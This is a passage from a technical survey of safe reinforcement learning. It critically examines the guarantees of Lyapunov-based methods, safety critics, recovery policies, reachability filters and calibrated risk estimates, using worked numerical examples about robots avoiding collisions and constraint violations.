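Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)) · Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε̃(s).

So in each state, the new policy may raise this total by at most the allowance. For L(s₀) to stay within d, the allowances summed over an average episode of the baseline must not exceed its spare budget, d − J_C(π_B).

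Larger allowances admit more policies, which improves the chance of admitting the best one. Chow and colleagues choose the allowances with a linear program that maximizes the sum of ε̃(s) over all states, subject to the spare budget. The solution puts the whole budget in the state that the baseline visits least, because each unit of allowance uses the least budget there. If the spare budget is 1 and the baseline visits that state once in 100 episodes, the allowance there is 100, and it is zero everywhere else.

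A simpler choice is to give every state the same allowance,

ε̃ = (d − J_C(π_B)) / E[T],

where T is the number of steps in an episode. Suppose every warehouse trip takes ten steps by either route. With a spare budget of 1, ε̃ is 0.1. The shortcut adds 4 to the expected cost, so the robot may take it with probability 0.1/4 = 1/40. That policy costs 0.1 and becomes the next baseline, with a spare budget of 0.9 and an allowance of 0.09. Each round spends a tenth of what is left. After 20 rounds the robot takes the shortcut about 22% of the time, approaching the optimal 25% from below.

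### Proposition 1: a feasible policy stays feasible

This procedure is called safe policy iteration. In each round, the algorithm computes the allowances, L, and the expected reward from every state under the current policy. It then solves a small linear program in each state, with one variable per action, to find the action probabilities that give the highest expected reward within the budget.

According to Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues, if the current policy is feasible, the next one is too, and its return is at least as high. The proof of feasibility repeats the argument above. The current policy is always within its own budget, so the program has a solution in every state. The algorithm chooses a new policy that satisfies the condition in every state, so that policy's cost return is at most L(s₀), which is at most d.

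This result is stronger than CPO's Proposition 2, which allows some slack and doesn't ensure that the next update has a solution. But it assumes that someone supplies a feasible first policy and that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities, computes L exactly and solves the program in every state. On a grid with 3,600 cells, Chow and colleagues needed about 25 seconds for each round of these programs.

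Feasibility is a separate matter from optimality. To prove that the budget admits an optimal policy, Chow and colleagues need a further condition, Assumption 1, which requires the baseline to be close to an optimal policy already. Part of it implies that, in every state, the total variation distance between the two policies is at most

(d − J_C(π_B)) / (2T̄²c_max),

where T̄ is the longest possible episode and c_max is the largest cost of a step. Their main planning task has episodes of up to 200 steps, a cost of 1 for each step on an obstacle, and a limit of 5. Even for a baseline with no cost at all, the distance could be no more than 5/80,000, or about 0.00006. The baseline would have to match an optimal policy almost perfectly in every state. If some policy could incur the maximum cost at every step of the longest episode, the other part of the assumption would require the distance to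 be zero.

Chow and colleagues call Assumption 1 "challenging" to verify because it requires estimating the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet. Their algorithm also uses a different allowance from the one in the optimality theorem, and they acknowledge that the algorithm has no optimality guarantee. Neither problem affects safety. Without Assumption 1, safe policy iteration may earn less reward than it could have, but its policies are still feasible.

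### What the deep-network versions replace

For problems with many states or unknown dynamics, Chow and colleagues propose two deep-network algorithms. Safe DQN (SDQN) builds on deep Q-learning, which learns action-values from stored experience. Safe policy improvement (SDPI) follows safe policy iteration more closely. Both replace every exact ingredient of Proposition 1:

| Exact method | SDQN and SDPI |
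|---|---|
| True expected cost and remaining episode length | Two networks trained on stored experience |
| Allowances calculated from exact values | One constant, calculated from the networks' outputs at the start |
| A linear program solved in every state | The program solved in a batch of sampled states |
| The policy made up of those solutions | A network trained to imitate them |
| A feasible first policy | A randomized first policy in the experiments |

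The first network, Q̂_C, estimates the future cost of an action, and the second, Q̂_T, estimates the number of steps left. Their sum Q̂_C + ε̃·Q̂_T replaces Q_L. The constant ε̃ comes from the same formula as before, but uses the networks' estimates at the start instead of the true values, so one wrong estimate there changes the allowance in every state. Suppose the current policy has a true cost of 0.8, the limit is 1 and episodes take ten steps. The correct allowance is 0.02. If the network estimates the cost as 0.5, the allowance becomes 0.05, and the next policy could have a true cost of 1.3 even if everything else were exact.

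The imitation step, called policy distillation, solves the linear program in each sampled state and trains the policy network to reproduce the resulting action probabilities. The training loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. This loss doesn't include the cost constraint, so it penalizes an error toward a dangerous action no more than an equally large error toward a harmless one. In states outside the batch, the policy depends on how the network generalizes.

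Small errors add up over an episode. If the new policy exceeds the condition by up to e in every state, the repeated argument gives only

J_C(π) ≤ d + e·E[T].

With a limit of 5, episodes of 200 steps and e = 0.05, the bound is 15. Also, e is a maximum over all the states the policy might reach, so a batch of sampled states isn't enough to determine it.

The starting policy is another gap between the theory and the experiments. Both algorithms, as listed, start from a feasible policy, but Chow and colleagues started their learning experiments from a randomized one to make the tasks harder. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to an infeasible policy. Such a policy has a negative spare budget, so ε̃ is negative too, and the condition then requires an improvement in every state, which is impossible wherever the policy already takes the action with the lowest constraint cost. Chow and colleagues report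 that once their algorithms found a safe policy, all the later ones stayed safe. This is encouraging, but they observed it in grid worlds, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The paper says that SDPI resembles safe policy iteration, and shares its safety during training, if the approximations "have low errors". It doesn't say how low the errors must be or bound the constraint violation when they are larger.

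### From every state to an average

SDQN and SDPI are designed for a short list of actions, but a robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to such robots by combining it with policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy network directly. The paper's first technique, θ-projection, looks for a change in the parameters that improves the reward and satisfies the Lyapunov condition.

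The condition is a complicated function of the parameters, so they replace it with its first-order Taylor expansion around the baseline:

x·∇E[Q_L(s, a)] ≤ ε̃(s), for every state s.

A robot has infinitely many states, so a single vector x would have to satisfy infinitely many constraints. It would be enough to check the worst state, but Chow and colleagues reject this because a maximum isn't differentiable and could make training unstable. They average both sides over M sampled states instead:

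x·(1/M)Σᵢ∇E[Q_L(sᵢ, a)] ≤ (1/M)Σᵢε̃(sᵢ).

They cite as a precedent trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method CPO extends, which limits the average KL divergence instead of its maximum over states.

The averaged constraint turns out to be a familiar one. With discounting, the constant allowance is ε̃ = (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B)). The allowances add the same amount to Q_L for every action, so they drop out of the gradient and leave only the ordinary cost values Q_C. Dividing by 1−γ and rearranging gives

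J_C(π_B) + (1/(1−γ))·x·(1/M)Σᵢ∇E[Q_C(sᵢ, a)] ≤ d,

which is CPO's linearized constraint. Chow and colleagues present this as a strength of their framework, since it includes CPO, apart from the line search, as a special case. But it also means that θ-projection has lost the advantage that the Lyapunov approach had over CPO. It checks the new policy only on the old policy's states and, like PCPO, it has no line search.

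### A rare state that the average overlooks

An example with exact values shows how much the averaging matters. Suppose every episode has two steps and the baseline policy never incurs a cost. Its first step leads to a rare state r with probability 0.01 and to an ordinary state otherwise. In r, an alternative action would incur a cost of 10. The limit is 1, which divided over two steps gives a constant allowance of 0.5 per step.

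The constraint in each state prevents the agent from switching entirely to the alternative in r, which would raise the cost there by 10. The agent may take the alternative at most 5% of the time. The constraint doesn't limit how often the agent enters r, because the baseline behaves harmlessly there. Even if the agent always enters r, its expected cost is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is within the limit.

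The result is different when the constraint is averaged over visited states. Half of those states are the starting state, and only 0.5% are r. Always taking the alternative in r therefore raises the average by 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, well below the allowance of 0.5. Entering r more often adds nothing, because the average is still calculated as if the policy followed the harmless baseline afterwards. A policy that always enters r and takes the alternative there passes the check, although its true cost is 10.

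Constraints in every state can also allow the alternative, but only if the agent doesn't enter r more often. The original linear program would put the whole allowance in r, since the baseline visits it least. The budget in r would be 100, which is enough for the alternative, but the budget at the start would be 1. The agent could therefore enter r at most one time in 100, and its expected cost could not exceed 0.1. The constraint at the start depends on what the agent is now allowed to do in r, and averaging the constraints removes this dependence.

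A trust region prevents such a sudden change. (The PPO version of θ-projection does this with a penalty on KL divergence, whose weight the designer tunes.) Suppose the baseline takes the alternative one time in 1,000 when in r, and the average KL divergence over visited states may not exceed 0.01. A single update could then raise the expected cost to about 0.07 at most. The agent also runs each new policy before the next update, so r and its costs begin to appear in the data.

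The slower pace doesn't restore Proposition 1. The trust region is also an average in which r has little weight, so one update could raise the probability of the alternative in r from 0.1% to nearly 39%. Suppose the alternative costs 1,000 instead of 10, and one update raises the chance of entering r from 1% to 3% and the chance of then taking the alternative from 0.1% to 9.5%. The average KL divergence is about 0.008, within the trust region, and the predicted cost under the averaged constraint is 0.97, within the limit. The true cost is 0.03 × 0.095 × 1,000 = 2.85. Enforcing the constraint in r itself would have kept the probability of the alternative to about 0.15%.

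All of this assumes exact averages. A batch of 50 episodes has about a 60% chance of never visiting r, in which case the policy network's behavior there may change by any amount.

### Projecting the action instead of the parameters

The second technique in the 2019 paper, a-projection, keeps a separate check for each state. The policy network outputs an action, and a final "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the Lyapunov condition in the current state. This check runs in every state the agent visits, so it would apply in r even if no training batch had contained r.

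To make the correction quick to calculate, Chow and colleagues approximate the learned critic by a straight line around the baseline's action. Let g be the gradient of the estimated cost with respect to the action at that point. In its simplest form, the corrected action is

a = π_θ(s) − λg, where λ = max(0, [g·(π_θ(s) − π_B(s)) − ε̃] / (g·g)).

In the 2019 paper, the correction has a plus sign, which would push an unsafe action further over the limit. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, the version Chow, Nachum and colleagues published in 2020, has the right sign.

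The layer depends entirely on g, and in a rarely visited state the critic has had little data to learn it from. Even with a perfect critic, the straight line can underestimate a cost that rises slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the baseline action in r is a = 0 and the cost is 10a². The slope at zero is zero, so the layer allows a = 1, which has a cost of 10 when the allowance is 0.5. The published version can also pull the action toward the baseline, and Chow and colleagues argue that this keeps the neglected terms small. Pulling the action halfway back, to a = 0.5, reduces the cost to 2.5, which is still five times the allowance.

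They provide two remedies for approximation errors. After an infeasible update, the algorithm can take a step that only reduces the estimated cost, much like CPO's recovery step. A designer can also tighten the limit from d to d(1 − δ), where δ here is a safety factor between 0 and 1. Both are sensible, but no theorem establishes how large δ should be.

The preprint's abstract describes an agent that interacts with its environment "only through safe policies", which the published abstract weakens to "near-safe policies". In the published paper, Chow and colleagues also state that their algorithms, like CPO and PCPO, "have no provable safety guarantee" because they don't explicitly account for function approximation error. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that without such error both projections keep every intermediate policy safe. That claim is too strong for θ-projection, since the policy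 in r passes the averaged constraint even when every value is exact. In practice, all the methods in their simulated robot navigation task, including both projections, ended training with costs above the limit.

### Uncertainty estimates and guarantees under learned functions

*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) builds on SDQN and tries to detect when the learned functions are unreliable. The paper notes that SDQN needs a feasible starting policy, which is often unknown in complex tasks, and that neural networks tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Its method keeps the Lyapunov constraint and adds an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data and run with some of its units randomly switched off. The method uses the spread of their predictions to estimate the probability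 that an action will violate the constraint, and the agent chooses the action that looks safest. A Transformer, which can draw on a long history of observations, provides memory for tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

In the example, the networks' predictions for r would ideally differ because they were trained on so little data from it, and the agent would avoid the alternative. But networks can all make the same error. If they were trained only on harmless visits to r, they may all predict that it is harmless. The uncertainty estimate is therefore a useful warning, but it can't replace the missing condition in Proposition 1.

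Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, treat this as an open problem for the field. They warn that deep networks can produce Lyapunov functions that "appear stable on-policy but fail off-policy", meaning the condition seems to hold in the states the current policy visits but fails elsewhere. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to certify a changed policy. Other problems they list are the dependence on a safe starting policy, constraints that may have no solution, and projections that bias the policy gradient.

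In their review, Kushwaha and Biron write that Lyapunov methods for CMDPs, including the two projections, can enforce "hard safety at execution time". In the original papers, Chow and colleagues do not claim this for their algorithms with learned critics. Even the exact method limits only the expected cost, which Kushwaha and Biron describe as weaker than a limit at every step.

The review also describes a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that covers the states between samples. It learns a model of the system with error bars and checks a Lyapunov condition on a grid of states. The condition must hold with a margin, based on how quickly the functions involved can change, so that a successful check at one grid point covers the space around it. This restores a guarantee for every state in the certified region, if the error bars and the assumed rates of change are right. According to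 Kushwaha and Biron, the method needs a safe starting policy, behaves conservatively and scales poorly. A grid over a robot's states also has the same size problem as the exact linear program for CMDPs.

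## Safety critics and recovery policies: bounds that assume a correct risk estimate

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. It can learn from a signal as simple as whether the robot has fallen over. The agent checks each action with the critic before taking it. If the estimated risk is too high, the agent picks another action or switches to a recovery policy, a second policy trained to get out of danger. Like the safety layer in a-projection, this check runs in every state the agent visits. But the safety arguments for these critics assume that their risk estimates are either correct or too high.

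### A critic trained to exaggerate risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to make the critic err toward caution by training it to overestimate risk. In their method, CSC, an episode ends at the first failure, so the cost return J_C is the probability of failure and the limit d is the highest acceptable probability. CSC uses the critic to reject risky actions during data collection and in the constraint on each policy update.

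An ordinary critic learns by matching a target, which is 1 if the agent has failed and otherwise γ times the critic's own estimate one step later. CSC adds a term from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from stored data that deliberately keeps reward estimates low. For a risk estimate, the cautious direction is up, so CSC reverses the sign and minimizes

α·(E_data[Q_C] − E_π[Q_C]) + ½·E[(Q_C − target)²].

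The term in α raises the scores of actions that the current policy π would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the stored data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one exact update:

Q_C(s, a) = target + α·(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where β(a|s) is how often the agent took action a in state s in the stored data.

Suppose the warehouse robot took the shortcut in 25% of the stored trips, its current policy takes it 30% of the time, and α = 0.5. The update overestimates the risk of the shortcut by 0.10 and underestimates the risk of the detour by 0.03. Weighted by how often the policy takes each route, the average overestimate is only 0.007, so the critic is conservative on average but not for every action. If the policy took the shortcut only 5% of the time, the update would underestimate its risk by 0.4, and a shortcut with a 40% chance of failure would appear harmless.

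During data collection, the agent samples an action from its policy and executes it only if its score is at most

τ = (1 − γ)(d − Ĵ_C),

where Ĵ_C is the failure rate in the previous round of episodes. Otherwise it samples again. The policy update solves almost the same problem as CPO, with the critic supplying the cost advantages. CSC doesn't linearize the constraint. It moves the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that this lets it learn from a bare failure signal.

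### Theorem 1 and its sampling error

According to Theorem 1, each update satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − ω:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)².

The last term is the slack from CPO's Proposition 2, about 1,400ε at the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The sampling error ζ is the difference between the measured failure rate Ĵ_C and the true one. Δ, which is unrelated to the Δ in CPO's cost shaping, is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. This overestimation is meant to cancel the slack, and if Δ is large enough, the whole bound falls to d or below.

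The theorem bounds the sampling error by a constant divided by N, the number of samples. The proof of Theorem 3 in the same paper divides by √N instead, which is the usual rate for an average. If the true failure rate is 3%, for example, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than half the rate. With 10,000 episodes the error falls to 0.17 points, whereas it would fall to 0.017 points if it shrank in proportion to 1/N.

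Ĵ_C has another error that more episodes can't remove. The agent collects its data with the filter on, so Ĵ_C measures the failure rate of the filtered policy, but the proof uses it as an estimate for the policy without the filter. A policy that would fail half the time on its own could have a measured rate near zero if the filter caught its mistakes.

### Three premises of the proof

The proof assumes that the overestimation Δ is positive, based on conservative Q-learning. But Δ refers to advantages, which are differences between scores. A critic that adds 0.2 to every action's score overestimates the risk everywhere but leaves every advantage unchanged, so Δ is zero. The paper also defines Δ for the old policy's actions in one place and for the new policy's actions in another. The bound needs the latter, and the policy update tends to favor actions with low estimated risk, including those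 whose risk the critic underestimates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the network's errors early in training.

The guarantee requires every executed action to pass the test, but the algorithm sometimes executes actions that fail it. The main experiments used a limit of d = 0.03, so the threshold τ can never exceed 0.0003. The algorithm sets Ĵ_C equal to d before the first round, which makes τ zero. After any round with a failure rate above 3%, τ is negative, and no probability estimate can pass. If no action passes in 100 tries, the agent executes the one with the lowest score, even though that score is above the threshold (Appendix A.4). Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the guarantee early in training, while the critic is inaccurate, and report that the guarantee held for most of the training in their experiments. Taking the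 lowest of 100 scores is a reasonable fallback, but it tends to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

The proof of Lemma 1, on which the theorem rests, treats a test of the old policy's actions as if it also covered the new policy's. It starts from the fact that each executed action passed the test, then averages over untested actions drawn from the new policy. Suppose the old policy proposes a dangerous action with a score of 0.5 1% of the time. The filter rejects it every time, so all the executed actions pass. A single update within the trust region can raise the probability of the dangerous action to 3%. The new policy's average score is then at least 0.015, fifty times the highest possible τ.

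The lemma could instead rely on the constraint in the policy update, which does refer to the new policy, but the algorithm would then have to satisfy that constraint at every update. In practice, CSC alternates gradient steps on the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, and its line search checks only the KL divergence.

### An overestimate larger than the critic's range

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive a condition for keeping the failure probability under d. They cannot know ε before an update, so they use the bound ε ≤ 2, which follows from capping the critic's values at 1. The condition is

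Δ > 2√(2δ)·γ/(1−γ) + (1−γ)ζ.

The paper doesn't evaluate this condition, but we can do so from its settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 2 × 0.141 × 0.99/0.01, so Δ must exceed 28 even if there is no sampling error. Estimates of a probability lie between 0 and 1, so advantages lie between −1 and 1. No critic can therefore overestimate an advantage by more than 2, which makes the condition impossible to meet.

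True advantages can't exceed 1 in size either, so ε is at most 1, but this stricter bound only lowers the required error to 14, and the largest possible error is 2. A smaller trust region could make the requirement achievable, but with the paper's bound on ε, δ would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁵, some 200 times smaller than the value used. Even then, the critic would need the largest possible error, giving an advantage of 1 to actions whose true advantage is −1, which would make it useless for choosing actions.

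The paper converts the requirement on Δ into a lower bound on α, the weight that controls the overestimation. The bound is inversely proportional to a measure of how much the policy has changed since the previous update. For small changes, this measure is about twice the KL divergence, so a full-length update gives about 0.02, and α must exceed roughly 28/0.02 = 1,400. The experiments used α = 0.5. Shrinking the trust region raises the required α, because the policy changes less. At δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, α would have to be about 20,000, and in a state where the policy hasn't changed at all, no value is large enough.

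Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and found nearly the same performance. If overestimation produced the safety as the theorem describes, changing its weight a hundredfold should have had a visible effect. They also warn that a much larger α would make the critic reject nearly every action and halt the agent. CSC had fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, but Theorem 1 can't explain why.

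The paper's other two theorems build on the same condition. Under Theorem 3, the total number of failures grows no faster than √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of steps so far. The proof drops the Δ and trust-region terms together, which is valid only if Δ is large enough to outweigh the slack. The proof also requires a limit that tightens over time, but the experiments kept the limit fixed. For a robot with continuous states, the bound is infinite.

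Theorem 2 concerns reward and bounds how much the constraint slows learning. The slowdown adds a term to the bound proportional to the sum of the Lagrange multipliers over training, divided by the number of updates. The paper argues that the sum is bounded because the multipliers keep decreasing. But if they level off at a positive value, as expected when the constraint limits the policy, the sum keeps growing and the extra term never disappears.

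### SQRL: learning about danger somewhere else

A critic can learn to recognize failure only from examples of it. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) let the agent fail in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and then move it to the real task. Their method, SQRL, first trains a critic and a policy together in the safer setting. On the real task, it fine-tunes the policy and uses the critic to remove any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk at 0.3 meters per second and then has to run at 0.4.

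A critic trained on everything the agent had ever done would be too pessimistic, because a careful action early in training often came just before a reckless one. SQRL therefore trains the critic on episodes in which the critic itself was filtering the actions.

The theorem in the paper says that every policy during fine-tuning keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues list four assumptions and state that they make them for the analysis "but *not* in our experiments":

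- The critic gives the true risk of every action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with more than a minimum probability.
- The first stage covers all the states and actions that occur in the second.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The last of these assumptions is too weak for the proof, which requires an action that passes the filter. It requires only some chance of reaching a safe state, so an action that fails 99% of the time would satisfy it. When the program finds no such action that passes the filter, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, as CSC does.

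The critic also has to remain correct when the agent moves to a new setting. SQRL defines the true risk using the transition probabilities of the first setting, and the fine-tuning algorithm doesn't update the critic. In a variant of the walking task, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under the robot's feet for the second stage, so even a critic that was perfect in the first stage could be wrong in the second. SQRL still worked in that variant, which is evidence that moderate changes needn't ruin the critic, but the theorem doesn't cover such changes.

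### Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

CSC and SQRL make one policy responsible for both reward and safety. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, separate the two. A task policy pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. The critic, Q_risk(s, a), estimates the discounted probability of violating a constraint after action a:

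Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s already violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If its Q_risk is at most a threshold ε_risk, the agent executes it. If not, the agent executes an action from the recovery policy.

Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from stored examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by placing the agent at random and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm pulls a block out from among others, they provided 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were violations. This pretraining was critical for good performance. At this stage, however, the critic learns mainly about the kinds of failure that the designers thought to demonstrate.

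Recovery RL also adjusts the task policy's training data. When the warehouse robot's task policy proposes the shortcut, the recovery policy may turn the robot around instead. If the program stored the turn as the action taken, the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes the shortcut, and might keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the actual outcome, as if the shortcut had turned the robot around. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

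The paper's only safety argument is that the mechanism will protect the agent if the critic is correct and if executing the recovery policy reduces the critic's value. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. The second condition also depends on the critic, because the recovery policy learns by minimizing the critic's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the recovery policy can lower it while raising the true risk.

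Either condition can fail in practice. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but too late or without giving enough information to avoid it. On a physical surgical robot that used a camera to avoid obstacles, the recovery policy was not in control in any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger.

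### A critic that helps decide what it predicts

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the combined policy, which uses the critic to switch between the task policy and the recovery policy. So a change in the critic's estimates changes the policy, and therefore the true risk that the critic is supposed to estimate.

In some states, this makes a correct estimate impossible. Suppose the warehouse robot's task policy would keep driving close to a shelf, where each step has a 20% chance of a crash. The recovery policy would steer the robot away permanently, without any danger. Take γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, which the paper used for one of its navigation tasks.

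If the critic's score for driving on is 0.3 or less, the robot will drive on at every step. The true score then satisfies Q = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8Q), which gives Q = 0.44, so the critic's score is too low. If the critic's score is above 0.3, the recovery policy takes over at the next step, and the only danger from driving on now is a crash before then. The true score is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the critic's score is too high. Since no score is correct, a trained network would presumably hover around 0.3, with the robot sometimes driving on and sometimes turning away.

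The problem is less severe where a correct score does exist, but one error can still make other estimates wrong. Suppose the robot would crash if it drove fast in a certain aisle. If the critic estimates this risk correctly, the recovery policy will take over there, so entering the aisle is safe. If the critic underestimates the risk, the recovery policy won't take over, so entering the aisle becomes dangerous and an estimate that was correct for the entrance is now wrong.

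In an informal discussion of the theory, Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the task policy faces an environment that keeps changing, even within an episode, because the recovery policy and critic change what happens after each proposed action. Their analysis assumes that the environment stops changing after pretraining, but the algorithm keeps updating the critic and the recovery policy after every step.

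Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the circularity by training the components one at a time. A robot first moves at random while the critic learns to estimate the risk of doing so. A recovery policy then learns to minimize the critic's risk scores, and the task policy trains last, with both as safeguards. The critic now has a fixed quantity to estimate, but that quantity is the risk under random movement. A robot moving at random seldom gets far, so an action taken ten steps from a wall may get a low risk score even when a task policy heading straight for the wall will hit it.

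Wang and colleagues compared this critic, which is based on random movement, with the critic of a recovery policy trained directly to minimize cost. The critic based on random movement led to higher rewards and lower costs. They don't offer a safety guarantee, and costs fell during training but didn't reach zero. Some robots also got stuck at the edge of a danger zone, moving back and forth as control switched between the two policies. To reduce this, they rewarded the other policy for proposing actions similar to those of the recovery policy.

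### Discounting makes distant crashes look safe

Even a correct critic can allow an action that makes a crash certain. Q_risk is a probability of failure only if the discount factor γ_risk is 1. With a smaller γ_risk, Q_risk is lower the further away the crash is. At γ_risk = 0.8, a certain crash 15 steps ahead has a Q_risk of 0.8¹⁵ = 0.035. Recovery RL would let the agent continue toward that crash under any of the paper's thresholds, which range from 0.05 to 0.35.

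The discount factors in Recovery RL's experiments ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. From these and the thresholds, one can calculate how close a certain violation must be before the recovery policy takes over:

| Task | γ_risk | ε_risk | Steps before a certain violation when recovery begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
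| Block extraction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Block extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Maze from images | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Obstacle avoidance, physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

(The simulated tasks are for the version of the recovery policy that plans with a learned model.)

This warning time may be enough for a slow robot arm, which can stop almost at once, but it would be useless for a heavy vehicle that needs ten steps to brake. The threshold is also loose for immediate danger. In the first navigation task, an action with a 37% chance of a violation at the next step passes because its score is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.296.

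Thananjeyan and colleagues discounted so heavily because, with a discount factor closer to 1, the estimated risk spread so far from the obstacles that safe states were hard to tell from unsafe ones. They chose the discount factor and the threshold for each task to maximize the ratio of successes to violations. That is a sensible way to tune an algorithm, but as a result a threshold of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of failure.

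Discounting affects CSC as well. The paper defines J_C as the undiscounted probability of failure, but the inequality it takes from CPO applies to discounted costs. Episodes in its experiments lasted 500 steps, so at γ = 0.99 a policy that always fails at the last step has a discounted cost of 0.007, well under the limit of 0.03.

### Known dynamics and a verified safe set

Control engineers have a way of choosing when to switch that doesn't depend on a correct guess about the combined policy. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, explain the method, which is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with zero or less meaning failure. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows after action u. The value V(x) is the smallest margin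 that the system will ever have if it starts in x and acts as safely as possible from then on. It satisfies

V(x) = min{h(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}.

If V(x) is positive, some action leads to a next state with a value at least as high. So a system that starts in the safe set, where V is positive, can always stay there. The filter lets the ordinary controller act as long as the next state would have a positive value, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. By induction, the system never fails, however badly the ordinary controller behaves.

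The value depends only on the best possible control, so changing the task policy doesn't change it. This removes the circularity in Recovery RL, and the exact version has no discount factor to reduce the weight of a distant crash. But the argument needs known dynamics f and an exact V. Thananjeyan and colleagues identify the same missing premise when they compare Recovery RL with a controller by Fisac and colleagues, which has safety guarantees because it assumes known dynamics and a safe set that some action can always keep the system inside, even under disturbances. They write that Recovery RL would have similar theoretical properties under these assumptions.

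Like the exact linear program for CMDPs, this computation becomes impractical when the state has many variables. For a driving task with ten state variables, Tabbara and colleagues use a discounted version of the equation to train a network that approximates V, so the guarantee again depends on a learned estimate.

### Calibrating the estimate

Recent work tries to measure the critic's error instead of assuming that its risk estimates are correct, usually with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. This works for any model, but it requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. A change in the distribution of cases breaks this assumption.

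Tabbara and colleagues apply it to the switch between an ordinary controller and a learned safe policy. They collected 10,000 states from simulated drives, ran the safe policy from each, and compared the margin it achieved with the network's prediction to get the prediction's error. If the designer tolerates a 6% error rate, the method takes the overestimate that 94% of these errors don't exceed and subtracts it from every later prediction. The safe policy takes over when the corrected value is zero or less.

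The correction itself changes which states the car visits, so the new states are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this, and it mattered in their tests. They trained five networks and tried each in 50 simulated drives. All did better than the ordinary controller, which crashed or left the road in 46% of drives. But the most cautious network, the one with the largest correction, failed more often than the other four, in 22% of drives, while the best failed in 2%. They attribute this to the safe policy taking over so early that it faced situations unlike those in its training.

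They therefore test the complete system separately. They fix the combined policy, run it from N randomly chosen starting states, and count the failures, k. The probability of a safe drive then has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. This test measures the outcome directly, so it doesn't need a correct critic, but it does need a lot of data. Their combination of all five networks failed in 2 of 50 drives, which would support only 95% confidence that at least 88% of drives are safe.

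The cases used to set a calibrated threshold determine which error it bounds. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) stops a robot when a network predicts too low a chance of success, and sets the threshold using trajectories that succeeded. This bounds how often the robot stops when it would have succeeded, but not how often it continues toward a failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a learned model's predictions against actions that caused a spill. If the trajectories are exchangeable, the chance of accepting such an action is at most the chosen error rate. This bound is more useful for a safety filter than the first.

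Neither kind of test easily covers a policy that is still learning, because every update changes the states the policy visits. A designer could repeat the test by Tabbara and colleagues after each update, but showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The agent would have to run the new policy to collect those episodes.

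## Primal-dual methods: zero duality gap and averaged policies

CPO, the Lyapunov methods and safety critics all try to assess a policy or an action before the agent uses it. Primal-dual methods instead add a weighted penalty for cost to the objective, and adjust the weight after measuring how much cost the agent incurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes only small changes to the code of a standard algorithm. The methods rest on a theorem that the right weight gives exactly the best return that any feasible policy can earn. But the theorem guarantees only the value of that return, and the policy that training ends with can still be far over the cost limit.

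### A price on cost

The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative. It moves the constraint into the objective, and the result is the Lagrangian:

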